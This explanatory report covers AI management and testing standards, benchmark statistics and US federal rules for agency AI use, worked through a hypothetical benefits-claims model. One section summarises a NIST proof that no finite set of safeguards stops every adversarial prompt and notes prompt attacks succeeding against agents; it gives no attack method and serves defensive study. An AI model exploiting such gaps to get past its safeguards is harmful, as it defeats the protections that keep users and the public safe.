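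A certificate also doesn't show that a company obeys the law. Auditors consider whether the management system can keep the company within its legal obligations, but according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Product certification is separate too. ISO/IEC (2025) notes that a scheme for certifying AI products could use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating checks, but the product would still need its own assessment.

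### Comparison with the AI RMF

ISO/IEC 42001 cites the AI RMF on the roles people play in an AI system's life cycle, and the two documents cover many of the same topics.

| AI RMF function | Closest parts of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern | Clauses 5 and 7, and the controls on policies, responsibilities and suppliers |
| Map | Clause 4, and the impact assessment in clauses 6 and 8 |
| Measure | Clause 9, and the controls on testing and monitoring |
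| Manage | Risk treatment in clauses 6 and 8, and corrective action in clause 10 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about management than the AI RMF. An organisation can skip any of the AI RMF's subcategories, but it cannot claim to meet ISO/IEC 42001 without a policy, a risk assessment, an internal audit and a review by top management. It can exclude controls from Annex A but must give its reasons in writing, which the AI RMF does not require. An outside auditor can check that the organisation has met these requirements.

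NIST is more specific about what to test. Its Measure function has separate subcategories for safety, security, privacy, fairness and several other characteristics. ISO covers most of these under A.6.2.4, where an organisation defines its own tests. No control in Annex A mentions fairness or bias. The guidance in Annex B does, as an example of an objective an organisation might set and as a possible subject for an impact assessment. A company that screens job applicants could hardly carry out a serious impact assessment without considering discrimination, but it would choose how to measure it.

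The two documents can make up for each other's weaknesses. ISO allows organisations to take controls from other sources, so the screening company could add NIST's subcategory on fairness, Measure 2.11, to its statement of applicability. Its auditors could then check whether it had evaluated bias and recorded the results, but they would still have no outside limit to compare those results with.

### Who writes the standards

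ISO charges for most of its texts, including the rules that certification bodies follow. ISO (2025) lists ISO/IEC 42006, which contains the rules for auditing ISO/IEC 42001, at 159 Swiss francs, and the two documents together cost 384 francs. In Australia, ISO/IEC 42001 alone costs 242.18 Australian dollars, according to Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). These sums are small for a company seeking a certificate, but they may well deter a job applicant who wants to know what the certificate means.

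Helping to draft a standard costs far more than buying a copy. ISO does not pay the experts in its working groups, so they or their employers have to cover the time and travel. A large technology company can afford to send staff to meetings for the roughly 40 months that ISO/IEC 42001 took, and may profit from doing so, but a small charity usually can't afford to.

This imbalance underlies a common charge that industry has captured the standards committees that write its rules. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's standards bodies, face the same charge because their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Both committees work through national delegations, and company employees can serve as experts.

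The standards bodies defend themselves by pointing to their procedures. Countries vote rather than companies, so no company can pass a draft by sending more experts. ISO also lists 29 outside organisations that can contribute to SC 42's work as liaisons. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and a body that represents small businesses.

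Liaison organisations have no vote, and many of those listed represent industry or governments. Two are associations of firms that sell testing, inspection or certification, so the certification business also has a voice in the committee that wrote its rules. ISO's page does not list the experts who draft the texts or their employers, so outsiders cannot easily work out industry's share of the drafting.

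The content of ISO/IEC 42001 also does not show whether companies shaped the standard in their favour. It lets each company set its own limits on risk, which companies would probably want. But ISO also wrote it for organisations of every size and sector, and built it on a structure already used for its quality and security standards, so a committee with no company employees might have produced something similar. The drafting record would be better evidence if it showed that the committee had considered firmer requirements, such as a minimum set of tests for high-risk systems, and who had argued against them.

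## Do the standards say how to test an AI system?

ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF both call for testing but let the organisation choose the tests. ISO, IEC and NIST also publish documents about testing itself. Several explain in detail how to calculate an error rate, look for bias or report a result, but they generally let the user decide how good the result has to be.

A complete test standard specifies a vocabulary of agreed terms, a metric (what to measure), a procedure for measuring it and a pass mark. The bicycle helmet standard, EN 1078, has all four. Without the pass mark, a laboratory could still measure a helmet but couldn't say whether it was good enough to sell.

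### What the ISO/IEC documents specify

SC 42 has published three types of document on testing. A technical report (TR) only gives information. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but ISO uses it for subjects that are still developing. An international standard has gone through the full sequence of votes.

| Document | Type and year | Subject | What it specifies | Follow-up work |
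|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Technical report, 2021 | Bias | Vocabulary and metrics | A 2024 specification, TS 12791, on reducing bias |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, 2021 | Robustness of neural networks | Vocabulary and an overview of methods | Parts 2 and 3 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Technical specification, 2022 | Classification performance | Metrics, and how to measure and report them | A wider edition that adds other tasks, such as recommendation |
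| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International standard, 2023 | Robustness, using mathematical proof | Procedure | Part 3, on statistical methods |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Technical specification, 2025 | Testing AI systems in general | Procedure | Parts on red teaming and generative AI |

None of the five has a pass mark.

TS 4213 is the most useful of them for the model that sorts disability claims, because it covers systems that put each case into a category. Suppose the agency tests the model on 400 past claims that were not used to train it. Experienced examiners have judged 100 of them strong and 300 weak. The model sends 12 of the strong claims to the slow queue and 8 of the weak ones to the fast track, so it makes 20 errors.

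The agency can describe this result in several ways. The model is right about 95% of all claims, but it misses 12% of the strong ones, and about 8% of the claims on the fast track don't belong there. A supplier would probably advertise the 95%, but the 12% matters most to a claimant waiting for money. TS 4213 defines such metrics so that two testers who report the same one have calculated it in the same way, but the agency has to decide which matters most.

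TR 24027 describes where bias comes from and how to compare a system's treatment of different groups. One metric compares the share of strong claims in each group that reach the fast track. Another compares the share of all claims in each group that reach it. If claims based on cancer are strong more often than claims based on back pain, a model that sorted every claim correctly would look fair on the first metric and biased on the second. The report explains both metrics but doesn't recommend one over the other.

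Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs change. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which prove that a neural network behaves in a certain way for every input in a defined range. The agency might try to prove that changing a claimant's age by a year never moves a claim from one queue to the other. The agency itself would choose the range and the permitted change. Such a proof covers far more cases than any sample, but it is practical mainly for small networks. NIST regards formal verification of large models as generally not feasible.

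The 42119 series is the closest thing SC 42 has to a general manual on testing AI. TS 42119-2 adapts an existing family of software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. It covers topics such as planning tests according to risk and testing the data as well as the model. An agency that followed it would test in a more orderly way and keep better records.

### A worked test of the claims model

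The 400 claims are a sample, and another 400 would have produced a slightly different number of errors. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval. For 20 errors in 400 claims, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for proportions, runs from about 3.3% to 7.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true error rate in roughly 95% of samples.

Suppose that 40 of the 400 claims are based on mental illness and the model gets five of them wrong. Its error rate for this group is 12.5%, three times the 4.2% for everyone else. But with only 40 claims, the interval runs from about 5.5% to 26%. The model may be almost as accurate for people with mental illness as for other claimants, or it may get a quarter of their claims wrong.

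Whether the model passes depends on the rule the agency applies:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The overall error rate is at most 5% | 5.0% | Pass |
| The upper end of the overall interval is at most 5% | 7.6% | Fail |
| The upper end of the overall interval is at most 8% | 7.6% | Pass |
| No group has a measured error rate above 10% | 12.5% | Fail |
| No group has an interval entirely above 10% | 5.5% to 26% | Pass |
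| No group has more than twice the error rate of everyone else | 12.5% against 4.2% | Fail |

Each of these rules is defensible. The second is much stricter than the first, since a model can make at most 11 errors in 400 and still pass. The fifth is lenient towards small groups, because testing fewer claims widens the interval and makes it harder to fail. An agency that wanted to pass could test fewer claims from people with mental illness.

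Testing more claims based on mental illness would help somewhat. If the agency tested 400 and the error rate stayed at 12.5%, the interval would run from about 9.6% to 16%. The agency could then conclude that the model very likely does worse for this group, but it could not quite rule out a true error rate of 10% or lower.

The choice of groups also affects what the agency can conclude. If the 20 errors had fallen at random, a given group of 40 claims would contain five or more of them only about 4% of the time, so the result for mental illness deserves attention. But if the agency had divided all 400 claims into ten groups of 40, the chance that at least one group would contain five or more errors would be roughly one in three. An agency that names its groups before the test can draw firmer conclusions than one that searches afterwards for a bad result, or for a division in which every group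 looks fine.

Some of these choices are technical, and a standard could settle them for everybody. It could require testers to report intervals, name the groups in advance and test a minimum number of cases from each. The limit is harder to standardise, because it depends on how much harm a delay causes and how many examiners the agency can afford.

### Why NIST's testing standard won't prescribe tests

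NIST has tried to get testing standards written faster. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project on "zero drafts", in which it gathers comments, writes as complete a text as it can and proposes it to a standards body. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes the plan for the testing draft, which would go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 took it up, NIST would have no more influence over it than any other contributor.

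The planned standard would contain little about how to run a particular test. NIST thought the field was "developing too rapidly" for a specific or technical standard, so it proposed a framework for designing tests and put the methods in an appendix. TechNet (2025), an industry group of technology executives, welcomed the decision not to mandate methods. Its members had an interest in that decision, because they would have to follow any method that a law or contract later made compulsory. NIST's reason is still fair, because a standard that takes 40 months to write could easily prescribe tests that no longer suit the systems on sale.

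The outline is mostly about vocabulary, but it usefully distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of the people who will use it. If the agency's contract allows an error rate of 5%, the contractor can verify that the claims model stays within that limit. The agency would still have to validate the model by finding out whether people with strong claims get their money sooner. They might not if, for example, the fast track has too few examiners.

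NIST also explains why validation is difficult for AI in particular. The developer may not know how customers will use the model, and customers lack the developer's technical knowledge. A component that performs well in one test may also behave differently once people interact with it. Many test results will therefore be probabilities, and NIST wants testers to make this clear to anyone who relies on them.

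The pilot has not been especially quick. Its first draft text, on documentation, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the announcement, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Dunietz's slides in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* show work under way on documentation and testing, two of the four topics that NIST first offered. A zero draft may shorten the writing, but ISO's three rounds of voting still take eight months in all.

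In the meantime, NIST has offered organisations a method for building their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, has four stages that take an organisation from its own objectives to a set of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on whatever it wants to measure. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The framework should help an agency that doesn't know where to begin, but two agencies could use it on the same model and arrive at different tests.

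Other work is still focused on agreeing on terms. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft that classifies and names attacks on AI systems, with an emphasis on agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. NIST hopes other standards will build on this common language.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

Developers of general-purpose models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are sets of fixed tasks with a fixed scoring method. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released AI 800-2, a draft guideline on automated benchmarks, which a computer can run and score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides its advice into three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations.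 CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

A second publication, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, February 2026), covers the statistics. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. A single score often blurs the two. The agency cares about generalized accuracy, because it already has the right answers for the 400 test claims and wants to know how well the model would do on next year's. The intervals in the worked test are for generalized accuracy.

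NIST analysed results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks and found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model beat a rival's on a benchmark, even though a buyer would have little reason to expect it to do better on other questions.

NIST also tried a method that many evaluators don't use, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. It gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. It also revealed differences that don't show up in an average. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of tasks, one about reading tables and the other about spotting faulty logic. But when the models answered the same question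 repeatedly, their results were more consistent for the tables than for the logic.

For a buyer, consistency can matter as much as average accuracy. A claims model that gave a different answer each time it read the same claim would be hard to defend in an appeal, even if it was right 95% of the time. Researchers at Princeton University focused on reliability in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which gave CAISI their findings on AI agents.

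Better statistics cannot fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure. For example, a spelling test has poor construct validity as a test of intelligence, however precisely the teacher marks it.

The largest study of this problem is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They recorded how each paper defined the ability its benchmark was meant to measure, where the tasks came from, and how it scored and compared models.

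About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something whose definition was vague or disputed, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Around 27% used tasks that were convenient to obtain, such as questions from existing exams, which can distort results. An exam that bans calculators tends to use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model could score well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

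The study is good evidence that many benchmark scores have too little support. It doesn't show how many of the 445 benchmarks mislead people, because the reviewers examined the papers but did not check the scores against performance in real use. A benchmark with a vague definition may still predict what its users care about.

The claims model also has a construct validity problem. The agency counts an error whenever the model disagrees with the examiners who judged the 400 claims. If those examiners tended to underestimate mental illness, a model would score better by copying their mistakes than by correcting them. The true gap for claimants with mental illness might then be larger than the measured one. The agency could check this by looking at claims that examiners rejected but claimants later won on appeal.

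Governments have agreed on some practical steps for running an evaluation, but less on how to interpret the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) does not cover building an evaluation, interpreting its results, adversarial testing, or testing agents. For advice on agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents.

### Uplift studies and NIST's own tests

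A benchmark measures what a model can do alone. For some dangers, such as help with making weapons, governments also want to know how much more people can do with the model than without it. Researchers call this difference "uplift". On 24 November 2026, CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI under the government's new terminology, published a draft on uplift and asked for comments by 22 February. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), gives the draft's number as SP 2400-801.

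In a typical uplift study, researchers give the model to some participants, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest on a safe stand-in for the harmful task. Such studies are expensive, so they tend to be small. If 12 of 40 people succeeded with the model and 8 of 40 without it, the measured uplift would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to 28 points. Researchers could not tell from this result whether the model was harmless or helped a great deal. Even with thousands of participants, someone would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

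NIST has also begun to run tests itself. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which started in July 2026, scores models on data that their developers have never seen. This addresses a common weakness of public benchmarks, where a model can answer correctly from memory if the questions were in its training data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), an organisation can take part by submitting either a model or a dataset and task on which NIST will test leading models. NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

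AITE is the closest thing NIST offers for AI to the helmet laboratory, because every model gets the same data, metrics and scoring. It is very small so far, having opened with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participation is voluntary, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

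AITE has no passing score either. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that results may not carry over to new data and tasks, and that a score is not an endorsement of a product. A benefits agency would learn little about its claims model from a genomics leaderboard. It could learn more by offering NIST a set of past claims to use as a new test, if NIST accepted the data and privacy law allowed sharing it.

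### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

Most of the tests described so far measure how a system handles ordinary cases. Developers also have to consider people who look for inputs that make a system misbehave. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had published a mathematical proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every such input. NIST presented the proof as a reason to abandon "one and done" security, in which a developer builds the safeguards, tests them and moves on.

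*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) bases the argument on a result in logic, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats safeguards as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it.

The proof concerns statements of the form "no program of length *n* or less prints this prompt", where the developer's policy forbids the prompt. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text. But only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each prints at most one prompt. So for any *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

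Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that searches through all pairs of prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and then prints the prompt. The program needs only a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes few bits to write (a million takes 20). If *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n*, yet it prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts. A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which accept prompts of limited length.

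The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the safeguards block it. Vassilev concludes from it that some forbidden prompts will get past any policy, but that does not follow without a further assumption. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is a finite safeguard that nobody can get past, though it would make the system useless. The conclusion seems to need the premises that a useful system must answer a vast range of requests and that no set of rules can perfectly separate the harmless ones from the harmful ones.

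That premise is plausible, and there is also practical evidence for the conclusion. Vassilev cites recent experiments in which prompt attacks succeeded almost every time against agents built on language models. A modern system also accepts far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all. Developers therefore have good reason to expect that some attack will work, even if they doubt the theorem.

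A clean test result therefore has limited meaning. Suppose testers try 10,000 attacks on a model and none succeeds. If real attackers picked their prompts at random from the same collection, their success rate would probably be below about one in 3,000. But attackers learn from their failures and try something new, so this figure is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. No test could support a certificate stating that a model "cannot be made to" produce something.

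Testing is still useful despite the proof, which does not establish how many successful prompts exist, how long they take to find or how much damage they do, and does not give attackers a method for finding them. NIST reports that Vassilev recommends a constant search for new attacks, regular updates to block them, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make an attack cost more than attackers can afford. A standard could set measurable requirements for this work, such as how many hours skilled testers must spend on a system before its release, or how quickly a developer must fix a weakness they find.

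The proof matters much less for the claims model's 5% error rate, which was measured on ordinary claims that nobody wrote to deceive it. The test on 400 claims remains good evidence as long as new claims resemble the old ones. If the government changes the eligibility rules, or a new illness brings in claims unlike any in the test, the agency will have to test the model again.

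## What are US federal agencies told to do with AI standards?

The standards and guidelines covered so far let the organisation using them set most limits. The US government could tell its own agencies which standards to follow and how good the results must be, but it has not done so. A 1995 law directs agencies to prefer consensus standards to the government's own, but the main AI instructions now in force do not name any AI standard. Those instructions require agencies to test their riskiest AI systems, and each agency decides which of its systems those are.

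### The duty to prefer consensus standards

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 gives federal agencies a general duty to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies and activities. The Act counts "related management systems practices" as technical standards, so it covers documents like ISO/IEC 42001 as well as test methods.

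An agency may use a different standard if the consensus one conflicts with the law or is "otherwise impractical". OMB interprets "impractical" broadly in Circular A-119 to include standards that would not meet the agency's needs, would be ineffective or inefficient, or would be more burdensome or less useful than an alternative.

An agency that uses a government-unique standard in place of an existing consensus standard must explain why. The Act requires agency heads to send these explanations to OMB, which summarises them for Congress every year, though in practice NIST collects the reports. An agency does not have to report if no consensus standard exists.

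Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example hires a contractor to build its claims model and wants to specify how to calculate the error rate. ISO/IEC TS 4213 already defines such metrics, so the agency would probably have to explain why if it wrote its own definitions. It could also cap the error rate at 5% without departing from TS 4213, which sets no limit. OMB leaves decisions about acceptable risk to agencies.

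The duty also has little effect on an agency that sets no technical requirements. If the benefits agency bought a claims model and started using it without setting any, it would not have chosen a government standard over a consensus one, so it would have nothing to report under section 12(d). Any obligation to test the model would have to come from another source.

### How the AI instructions changed

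In December 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set out nine principles for the government's use of AI. It told agencies to list their AI uses and to keep using consensus standards where these were available and practical. The same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which required OMB to issue guidance to agencies. Two years later, the Advancing American AI Act made the lists of AI uses, known as inventories, a requirement in law.

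President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went much further. It contained more than 100 requirements, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One required OMB to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, based partly on NIST's AI RMF.

In March 2024, OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, encouraged agencies to use the AI RMF and international standards to cover risks that the memo's minimum practices missed. It also asked each agency's chief AI officer to encourage the use of consensus standards. Even at this high point, OMB did not require any agency to follow the AI RMF or an ISO/IEC standard on AI.

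Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order. M-24-10 therefore remained in effect until 3 April 2025, when OMB replaced it with memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force. A White House list of OMB memos from July 2026 shows no replacement, and an updated AI policy that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adopted in September 2026 follows parts of it. A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers contracts for language models.

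M-25-21 mentions neither NIST nor voluntary consensus standards. Its closest reference is a requirement that chief AI officers "represent their agency in and collaborate with" outside forums, such as standard-setting bodies. It doesn't tell agencies to use the standards those bodies write. Section 12(d) and Order 13960 still apply, with their exceptions for impractical standards.

Some of NIST's influence remains in requirements that don't name it. Agencies must still assess impacts, monitor systems and let people appeal, all of which the AI RMF recommends and M-24-10 required.

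### The seven minimum practices

The requirements that matter most apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on health, employment and access to government services. OMB lists seven minimum practices for such AI and attaches conditions to several of them:

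| Practice | What the agency must do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the AI and plan how to reduce its risks, reflecting expected real-world outcomes | None |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on people's rights | None, though updates are "as appropriate" |
| Monitoring | Test and review the AI periodically for harmful effects | "Where feasible" |
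| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the AI | None |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, and a fail-safe against significant harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" and consistent with existing practices |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the AI | "Where appropriate" |

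The testing requirement is only two sentences long. The second covers AI whose code, model or data the agency cannot see, which is common with purchased products. The agency must then test in some other way, for example by sending queries to the service and studying the answers. It can also give test data to the vendor and ask for the results, but then the vendor runs the test and sees the data.

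OMB doesn't specify how many cases to test, which groups to compare or what error rate is too high. An agency must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate. In the earlier worked test, the claims model sent 12% of strong claims to the slow queue. The agency could record that figure, accept it and launch the model without breaking any of the seven rules.

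The impact assessment is more demanding. The agency must support its expected benefits with metrics or analysis, compare the AI with its existing process, and show that the data suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who was not involved in development must review the assessment. After seeing the reviewer's comments, a named official must sign to accept the risk. This makes it harder for the agency to claim later that nobody knew about a problem. OMB does not require an outside auditor or a certificate at any point.

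M-24-10 also specifically required agencies to look for and reduce discrimination, and to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. M-25-21 has no separate practice for either. Agencies must still describe what their data contain about legally protected groups, plan how to reduce any unlawful discrimination they anticipate, and watch for violations of civil rights law where feasible. Through this work, the benefits agency might find that its model does worse on claims based on mental illness, but M-25-21 does not specifically require it to compare error rates between conditions.

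### "Must", "should" and the exceptions

OMB mostly uses "must" for governance and reporting. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, publish a plan for complying with M-25-21 and update its inventory every year. If a high-impact use of AI does not follow the minimum practices, the agency must safely end that use.

Much of the detailed advice on testing is optional. OMB says agencies are "encouraged", where practicable, to keep testing the AI they buy, including in real-world conditions, and to check that vendors have not trained their models on the test data. The duty to monitor high-impact AI overlaps with some of this advice, but it does not mention training on test data.

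OMB's memo is inconsistent about whether agencies must develop a policy on generative AI. The main text says they "should" do so within 270 days, but a table at the end lists the policy alongside mandatory actions. GAO treats it as a requirement.

The other deadlines are clearer. Agencies had 60 days from 3 April 2025 to appoint a chief AI officer, 180 days to publish a compliance plan, and a year to put the minimum practices in place. They must submit new compliance plans every two years until 2036.

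A chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular AI application. The officer must first conclude in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must confirm each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, except for information it cannot lawfully release.

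Pilot projects are exempt from the seven practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer approves them, but agencies must still follow the practices where practicable. The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems.

OMB enforces these rules through reports and reviews. OMB notes that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant whose application sat in the slow queue would need to rely on another law to sue the agency for skipping a test.

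### Classification decides whether an agency has to test

The seven practices apply only to uses that an agency classifies as high-impact. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as controlling traffic and identifying criminal suspects. An agency can treat a use in one of these categories as not high-impact if it documents why the use does not meet the definition.

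The claims model seems to fall in the category for decisions on applications for federal benefits. The agency could argue that the model only sorts claims and that an examiner makes every final decision, so the model's output is not a principal basis for any decision. That argument is weak because OMB's definition covers actions as well as decisions. Putting a claim in the seven-month queue is an action with a material effect on the claimant, and no human makes that choice. OMB also says that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

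The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used a similar argument in a memo on hiring dated 27 August 2026. Alder (2026) reported in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* that OPM concluded AI is usually not high-impact when used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring metrics. Yet the uses OMB presumes to be high-impact include pre-employment screening for federal jobs. OPM's chief information officer said the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that were treating any AI in hiring as high-impact.

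OPM says that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official "independently reviews supporting data", evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The decision then rests on the official's own justification. OPM does not argue that human involvement alone is enough.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and an AI tool ranks them. OPM's reasoning is fairly convincing if an official reads every application and forms a view of each before using the ranking. But if the official reads only the top 20, nobody has independently reviewed the other 480, and the ranking was the main reason for rejecting them. On a strict reading of OPM's own test, that use would be high-impact. However, the hiring agency classifies the use, and it may do so before anyone knows how officials will behave when they are busy.

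Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that clear instructions were generally a positive step, but worried that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, with a large effect on who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. OPM reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit a use. However, the label does bring testing and paperwork, which gives an agency in a hurry a reason to avoid it.

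OPM's reasoning depends on having enough staff to review what the AI produces. In October 2026 an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position could hardly rely on independent human review to keep a use out of the high-impact category.

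Other agencies have often used the "principal basis" argument. The 2025 inventories contain 110 uses that were presumed to be high-impact but that agencies ruled out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies ruled out about one use for every four they accepted as high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, said it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would probably cover most of the hiring tools that OPM leaves out, along with some trivial ones.

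Wirtschafter's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Those 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, among them tools for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses were labeled high-impact in 2025 after not being classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024. Most classifications therefore survived the change of administration, but some of the uses that lost theirs affect people who may never learn that AI was involved.

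### How well agencies comply

Agencies were slow to follow even the early AI mandates. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a Stanford study (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), checked 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act and two executive orders, including Order 13960. From public information, the study could confirm that the government had met only some of them, fewer than 40%. The true rate could be higher, because some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence. But nearly half of the agencies examined, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the required inventory of their AI uses.

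The number of government-wide AI requirements has since grown. GAO counted 94 in laws, orders and guidance as of July 2025, but did not check whether agencies met all of them. It did follow up on 35 recommendations about earlier requirements, which it had made to 19 agencies in December 2023, and found that agencies had carried out four.

OMB required every agency that used or expected to use AI to produce a plan for complying with M-25-21 by 30 September 2025. That autumn, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, could find only about 20 plans.

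In their AI inventories for 2025, agencies reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Nearly half of the high-impact uses, 215, were at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article put growth at 105% from a 2024 total of 1,757, while Brookings used a higher 2024 total and found growth of 69%. Some of the increase reflects better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to list research and development projects.

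These totals omit intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense, and many ordinary uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, collectively, but they must list each high-impact use separately.

For each high-impact use in full operation, the inventory has nine fields on risk management. Seven are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has tested the AI before deployment and whether it has completed an impact assessment. In the other two, the agency describes potential impacts and explains how it consulted users and the public. None of the nine fields requires an error rate or any other test result, so even if the benefits agency filled in every field truthfully, a reader would not know how many strong claims its model delays.

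Many agencies left required fields blank. Brookings found that over 85% of high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. An agency may have followed a practice without reporting it, and several agencies updated their entries around the April 2026 deadline, so less information is probably missing now.

The deadline for the minimum practices was 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done:

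| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation; withdrew four others to an earlier stage or retired them |
| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed monitoring still in development and no completed independent review |
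| State | Retired one high-impact use; two others had no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one remaining use in operation did not meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact uses in operation |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

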